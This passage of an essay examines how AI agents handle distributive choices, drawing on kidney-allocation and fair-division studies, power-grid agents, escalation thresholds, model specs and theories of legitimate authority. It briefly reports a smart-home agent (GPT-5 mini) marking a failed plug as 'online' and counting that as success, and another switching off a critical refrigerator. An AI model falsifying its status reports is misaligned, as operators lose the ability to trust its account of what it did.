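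In the first experiment, patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. When only age or only drinking differed, the models generally agreed with most people, favoring the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They were less consistent about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer people relying on them, the opposite of the majority view.

The second experiment shows how the models combined these traits. Patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and were either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer, which makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs. The 289 human participants tended to put age first, but might still choose the older patient when the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter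 drinker, whatever the other traits.

A rule of this kind puts one factor ahead of any amount of the others. On the two-zone grid, the equivalent would be minimizing dollar losses no matter how many households lost power. An official who read a single answer from one of the DeepSeek models might find it sensible, since many people would also favor the younger patient in that case. To see the problem, someone would have to change the patients' other traits and find that the answer never changes.

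The models' choices differed most from people's in cases where people disagreed among themselves. When one patient was better placed on every trait, more than 90 percent of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. In harder cases, the models gave more weight than people did to expected years of life gained and to how many hours the patient would work after the transplant, and less weight to time spent waiting and to obesity. The models' emphasis on years gained resembles the early proposal for US kidney allocation that patients and doctors resisted.

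Across the first experiment's 14 questions, 17.3 percent of human answers went against the majority. Each model answered the full set 60 times and was more consistent, with minority answers making up 0.2 to 6.2 percent of the total, depending on the model. Transplant formulas are consistent too, but officials publish them and patients can object. If many hospitals consulted the same model, patients on the losing side of a close question could lose every time under a rule that nobody had adopted.

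Dickerson and colleagues then offered a third option, flipping a coin. People used it across most questions, while the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models but much less than people. Rewording the option as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

### Can training teach a model when to hesitate?

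Dickerson and colleagues also trained four smaller open models on human decisions. For each of 132 people, they used 30 decisions for training and 10 for testing. The method, low-rank adaptation, trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Qwen-3-14B improved the most, from predicting 58 percent of the choices to 77 percent. A decision tree, a much simpler statistical model fitted to the same data, reached 78 percent.

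Before training, none of the four models used a coin flip when one was available. After training, they used it often, but more than 60 percent of their flips came in cases where the person had made a definite choice, and they did not flip in more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had. An agent trained this way might seem cautious to its operator while still deciding most of the cases that people left to a coin flip.

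Interviews help explain why these choices are hard to imitate. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 members of the US public about who should get a kidney. Half used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't capture. For example, someone might ignore age until a patient is over 70 and then count it heavily. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgments, and some said more information about the patients might change their minds. Four changed an opinion during the interview.

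The interviews covered only 20 people, none of whom were making a real allocation. But they suggest that people choose a coin flip in a survey for different reasons, such as thinking the patients have equal claims or wanting to know more about them. A training example that records only "flip a coin" can't teach a model the difference. Thirteen of the 20 thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, and 17 wanted it used cautiously with substantial human oversight.

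Even if a model matched the public's answers, it would not have a mandate, because the survey participants were answering hypothetical questions and nobody had authorized them to set transplant policy.

### When models choose a lottery

Newer models behaved quite differently in a later experiment. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, which gave 19 configurations. Each model had to decide which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients were identical except that Patient B used to drink heavily, take drugs or smoke. The model could choose Patient A, choose Patient B or decide randomly.

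People in the original human study chose Patient A 67.6 percent of the time and Patient B 3.2 percent, while the models decided randomly in 82.6 percent of trials. This wasn't because the models considered Patient B blameless, since in a related set of questions, models and people rated such patients' responsibility for their behavior almost identically, at 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. But the models agreed more strongly that deciding on the basis of the behavior would be unfair, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people.

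Models avoid coin flips in one kidney study and favor a lottery in another. Hosseini and colleagues argue that this is because the two studies vary different patient traits. Models act on age and general health because these are widely accepted reasons for preferring one patient, but they decline to use past behavior when it is the only difference. This explanation is plausible, and the wording of the option doesn't seem to account for the result, since five of the models chose "flip a coin" almost as often as "decide randomly." But Llama 3.3 is the only model that appears in both studies, so some of the difference between the results could come from newer training.

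Results also varied widely between models. Llama 4 Scout chose Patient A almost every time and never randomized, while GPT-5.4 mini chose Patient B in about 20 percent of trials. Random choices fell from 83 to 64 percent when the researchers asked the allocation question in a fresh conversation, without the earlier scenarios and questions.

A lottery may be a good rule here. Some ventilator triage plans use one for patients with equal priority, and a person who thinks past behavior should never affect treatment would welcome it. But drawing lots is not a neutral choice for a model in this dispute about blame, since most people in the human study would have given the kidney to Patient A.

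The models' answers also depended on what Patient B could have known. They chose Patient A in 24.2 percent of trials when Patient B had known that the behavior could cause kidney failure, and in 7.5 percent when Patient B had no easy way to find out. Human responses barely changed. Hosseini and colleagues point out that the models' pattern treats patients from poorly informed communities more leniently, which some people would consider fair and others irrelevant to medical need.

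In one variation, the researchers relabeled the third option "decline to choose" and tested it on five models. The models selected it in 59.1 percent of trials, compared with 79.3 percent for "decide randomly." This variation came closer to letting a model hand back the decision, but the experiment included no person or body to receive it.

### What share would a model accept?

An agent may also act for one of the recipients, for example by negotiating for a neighborhood. In *Fair Like Us?*, the model is one of four pirates dividing ten items and judges its own share. The researchers gave the models the same questions, in the same order, that 150 people had answered.

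One of these questions shows how two common standards of fairness differ. The pirate answering values the whole treasure at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73. That is more than a quarter of the total, $59, so the share is proportional. But if another pirate received the diamond, the radio and the necklace, which the first pirate values at $77, the first pirate would prefer that bundle and the division would not be envy-free.

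Models applied stricter standards than people did. In a set of divisions that were proportional or met a weaker version of that standard, people who saw only their own bundle accepted 80 percent, while GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the main comparison, accepted 33 percent. When participants could see everyone's bundle, people accepted 86 percent and GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 19 percent. Greater capability didn't bring the models closer to people. GPT-5.6-Terra matched individual human answers 61 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the much smaller Phi-4.

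The wording of the question affected which standard three models used in their written reasoning. When the models were shown only their own bundle and asked whether their share was acceptable, they mostly checked whether it was proportional. When they were asked whether they wanted to swap with another pirate, they mostly considered their own gain, unless the division was already envy-free. An agent might therefore use one standard when asked whether the South could accept an outage plan and another when asked whether the South would trade places with the North.

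Indivisible items often can't be allocated so that nobody envies anyone else's share, and an agent that insists on this may also reject a compromise that the people it represents would accept. The experiment tested only treasure-style divisions in which recipients did not differ in need, so its results are weak evidence of how these models would judge an outage affecting someone on home oxygen.

### Agents that can cut demand

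The allocation experiments use hypothetical patients and pirates. Other researchers have begun letting language models control simulated power systems, where a routine repair can involve cutting someone's power.

*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for overloaded lines, voltages outside their limits and disconnected sections in a power grid. One language-model agent plans a repair, another part tests it on a simulated copy of the grid, and a validator checks the result. If the plan fails or makes things worse, the system undoes it and tries again. The planner has instructions to try switching lines first, then using batteries, and only then cutting demand.

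The tool for cutting demand works on a bus, a connection point in the grid model. If the original demand at bus *i* is *P*ᵢ and the agent cuts a fraction *γ*ᵢ of it, the new demand is

*P*ᵢ′ = *P*ᵢ(1 − *γ*ᵢ)

Zhang and colleagues tested six models on standard networks with up to 69 buses. Four, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1, resolved every scenario. The researchers present the system as an exploration, not a finished product, and sensibly prefer measures that don't interrupt supply.

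But the grid model represents demand only as power at each bus. It has no data on households, medical equipment or earlier outages. If North and South were each a single bus, the planner could not tell from the network data that the South had twice as many households.

Zhang and colleagues' quality measure could favor concentrated cuts because it ranks solutions with fewer control actions higher. That makes sense for switches and equipment, but cutting 60 percent of demand at one bus is a single action, while cutting 20 percent at each of three similar buses takes three. If both plans fix the problem, the one that puts the whole burden in one place scores better. In the two-zone grid, cutting only one zone would also score better than the equal split.

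The researchers also kept the Gemini models' reasoning to a minimum to make them faster. In the mayor experiment, limiting explanations to one sentence made most models' allocations less equal. Nobody has shown that this also happens when an agent cuts power, but it would be worth checking before an operator shortens an agent's reasoning during an emergency.

*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) sets out a general rule that a language model may plan and explain the work, but every number it reports must come from a trusted tool and pass a check against physical and operational limits. One example, GridDebugAgent, diagnoses the problems that follow when a piece of equipment fails. It repaired 17 of 39 cases and reduced total violations by 52.3 percent. Another example, EVAgent, which schedules electric-car charging, left far less demand unmet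 than a language model working alone.

This rule guards against invented numbers and impossible plans, but like other grid checks, it doesn't cover who bears the burden. A total for unmet charging demand can be accurate without showing which drivers left with a half-empty battery, and a count of repaired violations doesn't show whether anyone lost supply because of a repair. Rojas and colleagues propose judging these systems on usefulness, correctness, safe failure and cost. An operator could add a table showing who bears the burden, which the trusted tools could calculate.

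### One house, two priorities

*Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) tested agents on a smaller scale. In 810 runs, nine language models managed a test home before, during and after simulated power outages. They had to charge an electric car if warned, use its battery to keep important devices running, and restore everything when the power returned. Each device was labeled critical or non-critical.

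One model, gpt-oss-20b, turned off a refrigerator even though it had been labeled critical for storing food. Another, GPT-5 mini, couldn't reconnect a television plug, so it changed the plug's reported status to "online" and then treated that status as proof that it had succeeded. If an agent managing a larger grid did the same thing, it could report that power had been restored to homes that still had none.

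The researchers used a program called GEPA to automatically rewrite the agents' instructions to improve their performance. For six of the nine models, the new instructions left more charge in the car but met less of the demand from critical devices. With Qwen3.8-27B, the share of critical demand met fell from 84 to 62 percent, while the charge remaining rose from 20 to 28 percent. The extra charge could help a family evacuate. But the automatic rewriting changed the balance between leaving safely and keeping the house running, and a family that installed the new agent might never know.

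Within one household, the people affected can discuss what matters most and change the settings, but a utility controlling thousands of homes would have to decide between households. The test home has labels for devices but doesn't represent individual people, even its residents, and the network data in Grid-Agent has no customers. Adding this information would be fairly easy, since a language model can read a note saying that a bus serves 200 homes with medical equipment. The model would still need guidance on how much that should count, and the kidney experiments suggest that some models would let one such fact override everything else.

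### A missing test

Like the studies of moral sensitivity, these experiments don't measure whether an agent notices a distributive choice that nobody has pointed out. In the kidney experiments, researchers ask the model who should receive the organ. The mayor's instructions mention fairness and report the Gini coefficient after every job. In the grid simulations, nothing prompts the agent to consider how its plan might shift burdens, but the researchers scored whether it fixed the network, not whether it mentioned who would lose power.

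The allocation studies also lag behind the current models. The 2025 mayor experiment tested models up to GPT-5 and its contemporaries, and the later studies go up to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6-Terra. None of them includes the stronger models the same companies released later in 2026. Those models may notice more, but that isn't a safe assumption, because more capable models in the pirate study were no closer to human judgments.

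A suitable test could use a task like the two-zone grid. Researchers would ask an agent only for a low-cost plan that keeps the lines within their limits, and the project files would include the number of households in each zone. Two plans would cost nearly the same but cut power to different people. The researchers would check whether the agent reported both plans and who would lose power under each.

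Some tasks should contain only technical choices; otherwise, an agent that warned about every task would get a perfect score. In others, the researchers could leave out the household counts and see whether the agent asks for them or treats two buses with the same demand as interchangeable.

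## When should an agent stop and ask, and when should it proceed?

An agent that notices a distributive choice still has to decide whether to interrupt anyone about it. Engineers usually say it should escalate when acting would have worse consequences on average than interrupting. Escalating means stopping before it acts and referring the choice to someone entitled to make it.

### What a question costs

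*Act or Escalate?*, the March 2026 study of when language models refer decisions to people, sets out the rule formally. If *p* is the agent's chance of being right, *w* the cost of a mistake and *c* the cost of a person's time, acting costs (1 − *p*)*w* on average and asking costs *c*. The agent should therefore ask when

*p* < 1 − *c*/*w*

Suppose an agent sends out repair crews for a water utility. It has to judge from a caller's description whether a leak is in the street main or in the customer's own pipe. Sending the wrong crew wastes $400, and having a dispatcher check costs $40, so the agent should ask if it is less than 1 − 40/400, or 90 percent, sure. If it is 85 percent sure, acting without checking wastes $60 on average, so it should ask. If it is 95 percent sure, acting wastes only $20 on average, so it should send the crew.

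If dispatchers are wrong 2 percent of the time, the expected cost of asking rises to $48 and the threshold falls to 88 percent. The threshold falls much further if waiting does damage. If the leak costs $10 a minute and the dispatcher takes 12 minutes to reply, asking costs $160 even if the dispatcher is never wrong, and the threshold is 60 percent. If the wait is 36 minutes or more, asking is never worth the cost.

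The rule also depends on an accurate *p*. An agent that overestimates its chance of being right by ten points will send a crew whenever the true chance is above 80 percent. At 82 percent, sending the crew without checking costs $72 on average, while a check costs $40.

### How cautious are the models?

The researchers asked eight models to predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, whether a hotel guest had canceled, or which of two movies a viewer had rated higher. Each model then saw its own prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. To separate caution from confidence, the researchers told the models how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases. They estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

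| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Implied cost of a mistake, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | – |

The last column shows what each threshold would imply about costs if the model were following the rule. The prompts behind these figures didn't mention costs, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself. But an operator who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would get far fewer questions without changing any instructions. Model size doesn't predict the difference, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one and the larger GPT-5 model was less cautious.

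Most models also overestimated their accuracy. On average they were right 75 to 80 percent of the time, but their estimates ranged from 76 to 97 percent. The researchers inferred these estimates from how often the models escalated when they weren't given the accuracy figure. GPT-5-mini's average estimate was close, at 80 percent against a true 78, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on some loan cases and overestimated it by as much as 27 on some cases of judging whether Wikipedia comments were toxic.

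Telling a model how much worse a mistake is than a review helped most when the model could also reason at length. With mistakes weighted four times as heavily as reviews, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly between acting and asking 62 percent of the time without being told the weights, 64 percent when told, and 79 percent when told and allowed extended reasoning. Training the model on worked calculations raised this to 100 percent, even on a kind of task left out of the training. Without the accuracy figure, however, the trained model chose correctly only about 84 percent of the time, because it made up a figure to put in the formula. An agent on an unfamiliar task usually has no such figure, so the training teaches it the arithmetic but leaves its estimate of *p* as uncertain as before.

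### Which missing facts are worth asking about?

An agent may also go wrong because nobody has told it something. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning staff, in which an operator knows facts missing from the agent's records. The value of a fact is the loss the agent still risks if it picks the safest plan without knowing whether the fact is true:

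value = min over plans *x* of max{loss of *x* if the fact is false, loss of *x* if it is true}

Asking a question has no value if the same plan is best whatever the answer. In a candy-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but doesn't change the best blend, so the agent doesn't need to ask for it. Asking for the true price of maltose can be useful because it changes the best blend.

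The four models tested produced unworkable first plans in 58 to 98 percent of tasks, compared with 5 to 28 percent when the researchers supplied all the facts at the start. The models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that changed the best plan. They also uncovered 32 to 41 percent of similar-sounding facts that made no difference, so their questions were only slightly better at finding relevant facts than irrelevant ones. On most of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 11 questions but uncovered only 37 percent of the relevant facts.

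The test is harsher than many workplaces in that the operator answers only questions about specific objects, so an agent can't ask "any other constraints?" and get the whole list. But it is also more forgiving, because the operator rejects plans that won't work. GLM-5.3 Flash asked fewer than one question per task, yet its share of unworkable plans fell from 98 to 58 percent after rejections and revisions. An operator might never reject an outage plan that puts the whole burden on one neighborhood, because that plan does work.

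### Why confidence isn't enough

The threshold rule assumes that each question has a right answer. *Act or Escalate?* defines that answer as whatever the person delegating the task would have chosen, and the researchers take it from the records. An agent that could predict a lender's past decisions perfectly would have no reason to ask about any loan, even if people disputed the lender's policy. An appendix applies the same method to a survey about whom a self-driving car should save in a crash. An agent could be certain of what a survey respondent would choose, but nobody has authorized that respondent to decide for the pedestrians.

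The rule also counts only losses to the person who delegated the task. A grid operator who cuts power to the South may lose very little. The agent could add the residents' losses to *w*, but it would have to put a value on an hour without power, and that value is what people disagree about.

Treating the price as a missing fact also doesn't solve the problem. In the two-zone grid, suppose λ, the price of a household-hour, might be $8, which favors cutting only the South, or $20, which favors cutting only the North. By Tang and colleagues' formula, the safest plan cuts about 17.6 MW in the North and 12.4 MW in the South, and it is at most 5.9 percent worse than the best plan at either price. That may be a decent compromise, but λ isn't a number the operator knows and forgot to mention. An agent that adopted the plan unasked would be choosing a compromise that nobody approved.

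### A second rule

For choices like this, the agent needs a rule about authority as well as confidence. It could go through these steps in order, using the detection checks for the first two:

1. If a mandate settles the choice for this use, the agent proceeds and applies the threshold rule only to doubts about facts.
2. If no mandate does, but the same plan is best across the range of views that people reasonably hold, the agent proceeds and notes the assumption.
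3. If the best plan changes within that range, but the worst-off group would lose little and someone could easily undo the decision, the agent proceeds and tells the operator what it chose.
4. If the loss would be large or hard to undo, the agent asks. If it can't wait for an answer, it follows an emergency default.

The order of the conditions in this proposal matters because an agent that combined them into one score could let a large saving make up for a missing mandate, even though a saving doesn't give anyone authority. The agent also shouldn't decide what counts as a small loss. The body that sets the mandate can define that, for example by letting the agent shift an outage by up to 15 minutes, with a monthly limit so that small shifts don't keep falling on the same street.

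An agent deciding whether to proceed should check whether people can recover from the effects of its action, as well as whether it can reverse the action itself. For example, a utility can restore power within minutes but can't undo the harm to someone whose breathing machine stopped during the outage.

### Four tasks

| Task | Does a mandate cover it? | Does the best plan depend on a disputed weight? | Stakes for the worst-off | Time to ask | Action |
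|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing compute jobs | Usually | Sometimes | Low, easy to make up | Plenty | Proceed |
| Rotating outages under an approved plan | Yes | Yes | High | Little | Proceed |
| Changing that plan | No | Yes | High | Weeks | Ask |
| An emergency the plan doesn't cover | No | Yes | High | Minutes | Follow the default and ask at the same time |

An agent that balances computing jobs might delay the marketing team's overnight report by 20 minutes so that payroll finishes sooner. The company is entitled to set that priority and can reverse it the next night. The agent should proceed, but keep a running total of each team's delays in case the same team always waits. If the servers also process hospital scans, a delay could affect patients, so the agent should check again before proceeding.

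Rotating outages can do far more harm, but here the agent should also proceed. If a regulator has approved equal turns, stopping to ask whether they are fair would only delay the next household's power. A doubt about the facts can justify asking, though. Suppose the agent finds signs of a new dialysis clinic on a circuit that the utility lists as having no critical sites. Even if it is 97 percent sure the list is right, it should call to check, because a mistake could kill someone and a call takes two minutes. Skipping the circuit in the meantime is sensible, but another circuit then has to take its turn.

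A mandate can also stop fitting the situation. Residents may accept rotating outages because they expect their power back after an hour or two. But if a utility has to cut as much power as many Texas utilities did in 2021, some neighborhoods may go without power until the crisis ends. An approved plan should therefore state the largest cut it covers.

The two rules differ most when the agent is considering a change to the plan. Take the utility with three areas, where equal rotation cuts power to each area for two hours at a total cost of $600,000. The agent finds that cutting power to A and B for three hours each and sparing C would cost $540,000. It is certain of the arithmetic after checking it, so under the threshold rule it should go ahead. Under the second rule it should ask, because the change would take another hour of power from everyone in A and B to save money. If the next shortage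 is weeks away, asking does little harm, and the agent can keep to the approved plan until it gets an answer.

### When nobody can answer in time

Suppose a fire at a substation leaves area C's switches out of reach during a shortage, and the grid operator needs 20 MW cut within ten minutes. The approved plan relies on three areas taking turns and doesn't cover what happens when only two can. Waiting could bring down the whole grid, so the agent has to cut power before people can decide which area should lose it.

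The best preparation is to agree on a default. For example, the areas still available for cuts could take turns losing power for 30 minutes while the agent contacts the people in charge. Over six hours, A and B would each lose three hours of power. If an official replied after one hour, each would have lost only 30 minutes, and the official could still choose almost any division of the rest. Under the cheapest plan, which cuts only A, A would have been without power for the whole hour.

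A cautious default still favors some people over others. Rotating half-hour outages protect someone whose medical device has a one-hour battery, but they may be worse than a single long outage for a factory that takes four hours to restart. So the body that approves the main plan should approve the default too. If there is no default, the agent should follow the last approved rule as closely as it can and hand control to the operator on duty as soon as that person can take it.

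The agent should record what it knew, which plans it considered, whom it tried to reach and when, and how long each area went without power. With that record, the utility could make up for some of the unfairness. Under the approved plan, A and B would each have lost power for two hours. Each lost it for an extra hour in C's place, so C could take an earlier turn next time. A review should follow within a fixed period, and the default should expire when the emergency ends. Otherwise, an improvised response to a fire could become the utility's regular policy because nobody replaced it.

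### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the company's rulebook for its models, required an agent and its user to agree on a "scope of autonomy", including which goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. The agent had to ask before going beyond that scope, even if doing so seemed to be in the user's interest. It also had to prefer actions that were easy to reverse and caused little disruption to the user or anyone else. In one example, a user asks the model to clean up a mailbox, and it offers to list the newsletters before unsubscribing and to archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them.

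These rules would stop an agent from changing an approved outage plan on its own, but parts of them work badly in emergencies. Models had to default to inaction when two of the most binding rules conflicted, and on a grid short of power, inaction can cause a collapse. Every scope also needed a timer, after which the agent would stop acting until someone confirmed a new scope. If the timer ran out mid-rotation, the area without power would stay that way unless the utility had arranged for someone to take over.

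OpenAI replaced that version on October 29, 2026, after an intermediate revision in August. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the August and October texts, describes two relevant changes. A new rule, which no user or developer can override, requires models to cooperate with oversight, correction and shutdown. Models must also accept that their judgment may be wrong even when they are confident, and should raise disagreements through proper channels where available.

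The rule on side effects, by contrast, moved from a level that nobody can override to one that users can. Models now need explicit, specific permission before imposing a much larger burden on the user than the request implies, or before harming other people beyond what social norms allow. They should also point out trade-offs between cost, speed and quality when necessary. This rule is the part of the Spec most relevant to the two-zone grid, but the permission comes from the user, so a grid operator can agree to an outage in the South on behalf of people who never use the model. Utilities also routinely cut power during shortages, so a model might not consider the harm unusual enough to need permission.

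Cutting power is the task, so the outage isn't really a side effect either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz raises a similar problem in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). He asks why another passage, which requires models to treat side effects as real even in apparent simulations, doesn't cover direct effects too. He also regrets the weaker status of the side-effects rule, though he relays an AI model's view that the change makes no practical difference because users could already authorize most side effects.

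The Spec warns against a model that "privately decides" what a person really wants or "what future society should choose." That warning fits silent optimization well, though the passage goes on to discuss helping users reflect on their own decisions, such as whether to send an angry email. 日本時事新聞 describes another example, in which a user who once asked the model to prevent impulsive orders of sweets now wants a lava cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception. An agent could ask an operator the same question when a request departs from an approved plan. But unlike the user, who can waive a personal rule about cake, the operator can't waive the regulator's rule about outages.

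OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* (March 2026) also described agents as filling in details for themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. Its October announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, calls for good judgment in situations that instructions don't explicitly address. One of the updated Spec's five values is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That gives a model a reason to notice the South's losses, but no guidance on how much they should count. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

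Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models says that when aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which here means not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. The constitution discusses legitimacy mainly in connection with people who try to seize or abuse power, and tells Claude to consider whether they use a fair process, remain accountable and act openly. These tests would also work well for outages. A plan that a regulator adopted after a public hearing would pass all three. If an agent changed that plan without announcing it, the change would fail at least the test of openness.

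Microsoft published a draft code for its models in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027.

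None of these provisions covers cases where a legitimate operator gives a lawful instruction that leaves open who should bear a burden. A model could follow all of them and still cut only the South without mentioning the alternatives, though it could also find grounds in them for speaking up. Operators can fill some of the gap. The 2025 Spec suggested recording each scope in a form with fields for permitted tools, maximum cost and latest time. A utility could add fields for the longest outage allowed in any area, the source of each disputed weight and the emergency default.

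### Would an agent that keeps asking be any use?

Critics of escalation object that people delegate work to avoid answering questions about it, and that they will stop reading the questions if they get too many. OpenAI gave this as a reason not to make scopes too narrow, since repeatedly confirming trivial actions could train users to approve everything automatically. This was a design concern, not a research finding, but simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose nine of an agent's 59 alarms concern real political decisions, and the reviewer has time to read 20 carefully. If the reviewer picks at random, about three of the nine get proper attention. If the agent filters by stakes and sends 15 cases, eight of them real, the reviewer can read all eight carefully, although the filter misses one.

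Agents can also ask about rules instead of individual actions. An agent that plans the two-zone grid every five minutes makes 48 plans in a four-hour shortage. Asking each time whether to cut the South would be absurd, but a regulator could set λ or require equal turns months in advance, and the agent could then run all 48 plans without interrupting anyone. This answers the objection for most routine work, but it doesn't help with new situations, and someone still has to notice when the rule no longer applies.

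The agent shouldn't read too much into an approval, either. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. After a wrong plan, 43 percent of their replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact that would fix it, even though they had the relevant notes in front of them. A busy engineer who types "ok" under a long report may not have read the paragraph on how the outage is divided. A short question that names the two plans and who loses power under each would be harder to approve by accident.

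Delay also hurts people, often different people from those a hasty decision would hurt. If the agent has already cut power to 15,000 households in the South and then waits two hours for a decision, those households lose 30,000 household-hours of power during the wait. Pausing has the same effect on them as deciding to keep their power off for those two hours. So when an agent asks, it should also state what will happen in the meantime, who will be affected, and when it will act if nobody replies.

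## Who is entitled to decide, and what should the agent put before them?

An agent that stops to ask will usually ask the person who assigned the task. That person can supply a missing fact but may have no right to choose between groups. A utility hires a grid engineer to keep the system running cheaply and safely. The job doesn't include deciding for everyone in both zones what an hour without power is worth in dollars. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that an AI system can follow its operator's intentions perfectly and still cause harm if the operator's goals conflict with those of other people and institutions.

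### Why good judgment doesn't confer authority

Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, imagine someone who invests well and has a friend who spends impulsively. The investor would make better decisions about the friend's money but isn't entitled to make them. The example separates legitimacy, which concerns who may hold a power, from fairness, accuracy, expertise and efficiency, which concern how well someone uses it. Public approval doesn't establish legitimacy either, because people can approve of an institution while misunderstanding what it does, as they did with Volkswagen and Enron before their misconduct came out.

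Stone and Mittelstadt then consider three ways in which power over other people might become legitimate. The first is consent, which has to be informed and voluntary. Households in the South can't give it, since most have only one electricity network. The second is public reason, which requires a justification that no reasonable person would reject. That would rule out cutting electricity by race, but reasonable people can still disagree about whether a household-hour is worth $8 or $20. The third is democratic authorization, in which everyone has equal influence over who holds the power and within what limits. They are most hopeful about this one, though they concede that real democracies fall well short of equal influence.

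Democratic authorization doesn't require a public vote on every circuit. For example, legislatures and regulators decide who may sell insurance and forbid certain kinds of discrimination, and insurers then set individual premiums. Stone and Mittelstadt also accept that an organization with a legitimate power may use software to exercise it. The software needs new approval when it changes who holds the power or what the holder can do. Their example is COMPAS, a risk score that gave a private company influence over which defendants US courts detained before trial. A utility creates a similar problem on a smaller scale if it buys an agent that decides for itself what "losses" means. The regulator gave that decision to the utility, if to anyone, but the software's developer now makes part of it.

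In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) asks what power is used for, how it is used, and who uses it. Someone can use power for good ends and by a proper procedure without being entitled to it. Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, often reaches reasonable decisions by a careful procedure. But Facebook chose to create the board, so in Lazar's view the board has no authority to govern the site's users. That authority has to come from the community subject to the power, through democratic procedures, because otherwise its members can only hope that others will rule them well.

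Lazar allows an exception for grave emergencies in which unaccountable power may be the only way to prevent a disaster. The exception ends once people can reasonably resolve the objection to that power. A grid agent that has ten minutes to act can therefore justify a cut that it could not justify if it had three weeks to ask. Lazar writes mainly about search engines, social networks and other systems that connect people, and a utility's planning software affects far fewer people. The argument still applies to the software because households have no more control over the plan than users have over a social network.

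### Three kinds of decision

Public agencies make thousands of decisions that no legislature looks at, and most cause no difficulty. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) sorts these decisions into three types. The table adds an example of each from outage planning.

| Type of decision | Caputo's examples | In outage planning | What AI can usefully do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many cases, settled criteria | Benefits, licenses, permits | Deciding whether a home qualifies for the medical-equipment list | Match facts to criteria, explain results, flag unusual cases |
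| Technical rules, complex evidence | Air quality standards, drug approvals | Estimating what an outage costs a factory | Organize the evidence and make expert judgment easier to check |
| Trade-offs between values | Emissions against production, privacy against security | Setting the price of a household-hour | Set out the choice for a democratic body |

In the third type, people can agree on the science and still disagree about what to do. Courts can check that an agency kept a record and gave reasons, but Caputo argues that this kind of review can't replace approval by elected representatives. An AI system that claims to resolve such a trade-off without human participation risks what Caputo calls "values laundering," hiding a value judgment behind the apparent neutrality of an algorithm. A city council that knows it is choosing between neighborhoods, but doesn't want to be seen doing so,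 might welcome a report naming the "optimal" plan. Laundering can therefore differ from silent optimization, which hides the choice from the council itself.

A single task can contain all three types. Caputo lists air quality standards under technical rules, but setting one also involves deciding how much cost is justified to reduce a risk. An agent should therefore classify each contested number separately instead of labeling the whole task technical.

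Caputo proposes that agencies keep a dossier on every AI system they use, recording its purpose, tests and versions. Some updates would count as amendments to the rule the system applies, and would need a new public process. An update that made an outage planner count household-hours instead of dollars should count as an amendment.

Finding the right body can be difficult because authority can shift from one body to another. In 2024 the US Supreme Court stopped deferring to federal agencies' interpretations of the law. In June 2026 it overruled the precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. PJM's board had already approved its plan to cut power to data centers first when FERC ruled that the plan intruded on the states' authority. An agent therefore needs to check who currently has the mandate to decide.

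Most agents have no way to contact a regulator, and it would be alarming if they all did so on their own initiative. The agent will normally send the referral to the operator, stating that the operator's mandate doesn't cover the choice and naming the body whose mandate does. If the operator replies "just pick one," the agent should keep to the approved default, because the operator wasn't entitled to give that answer.

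### Four conditions for a fair rationing decision

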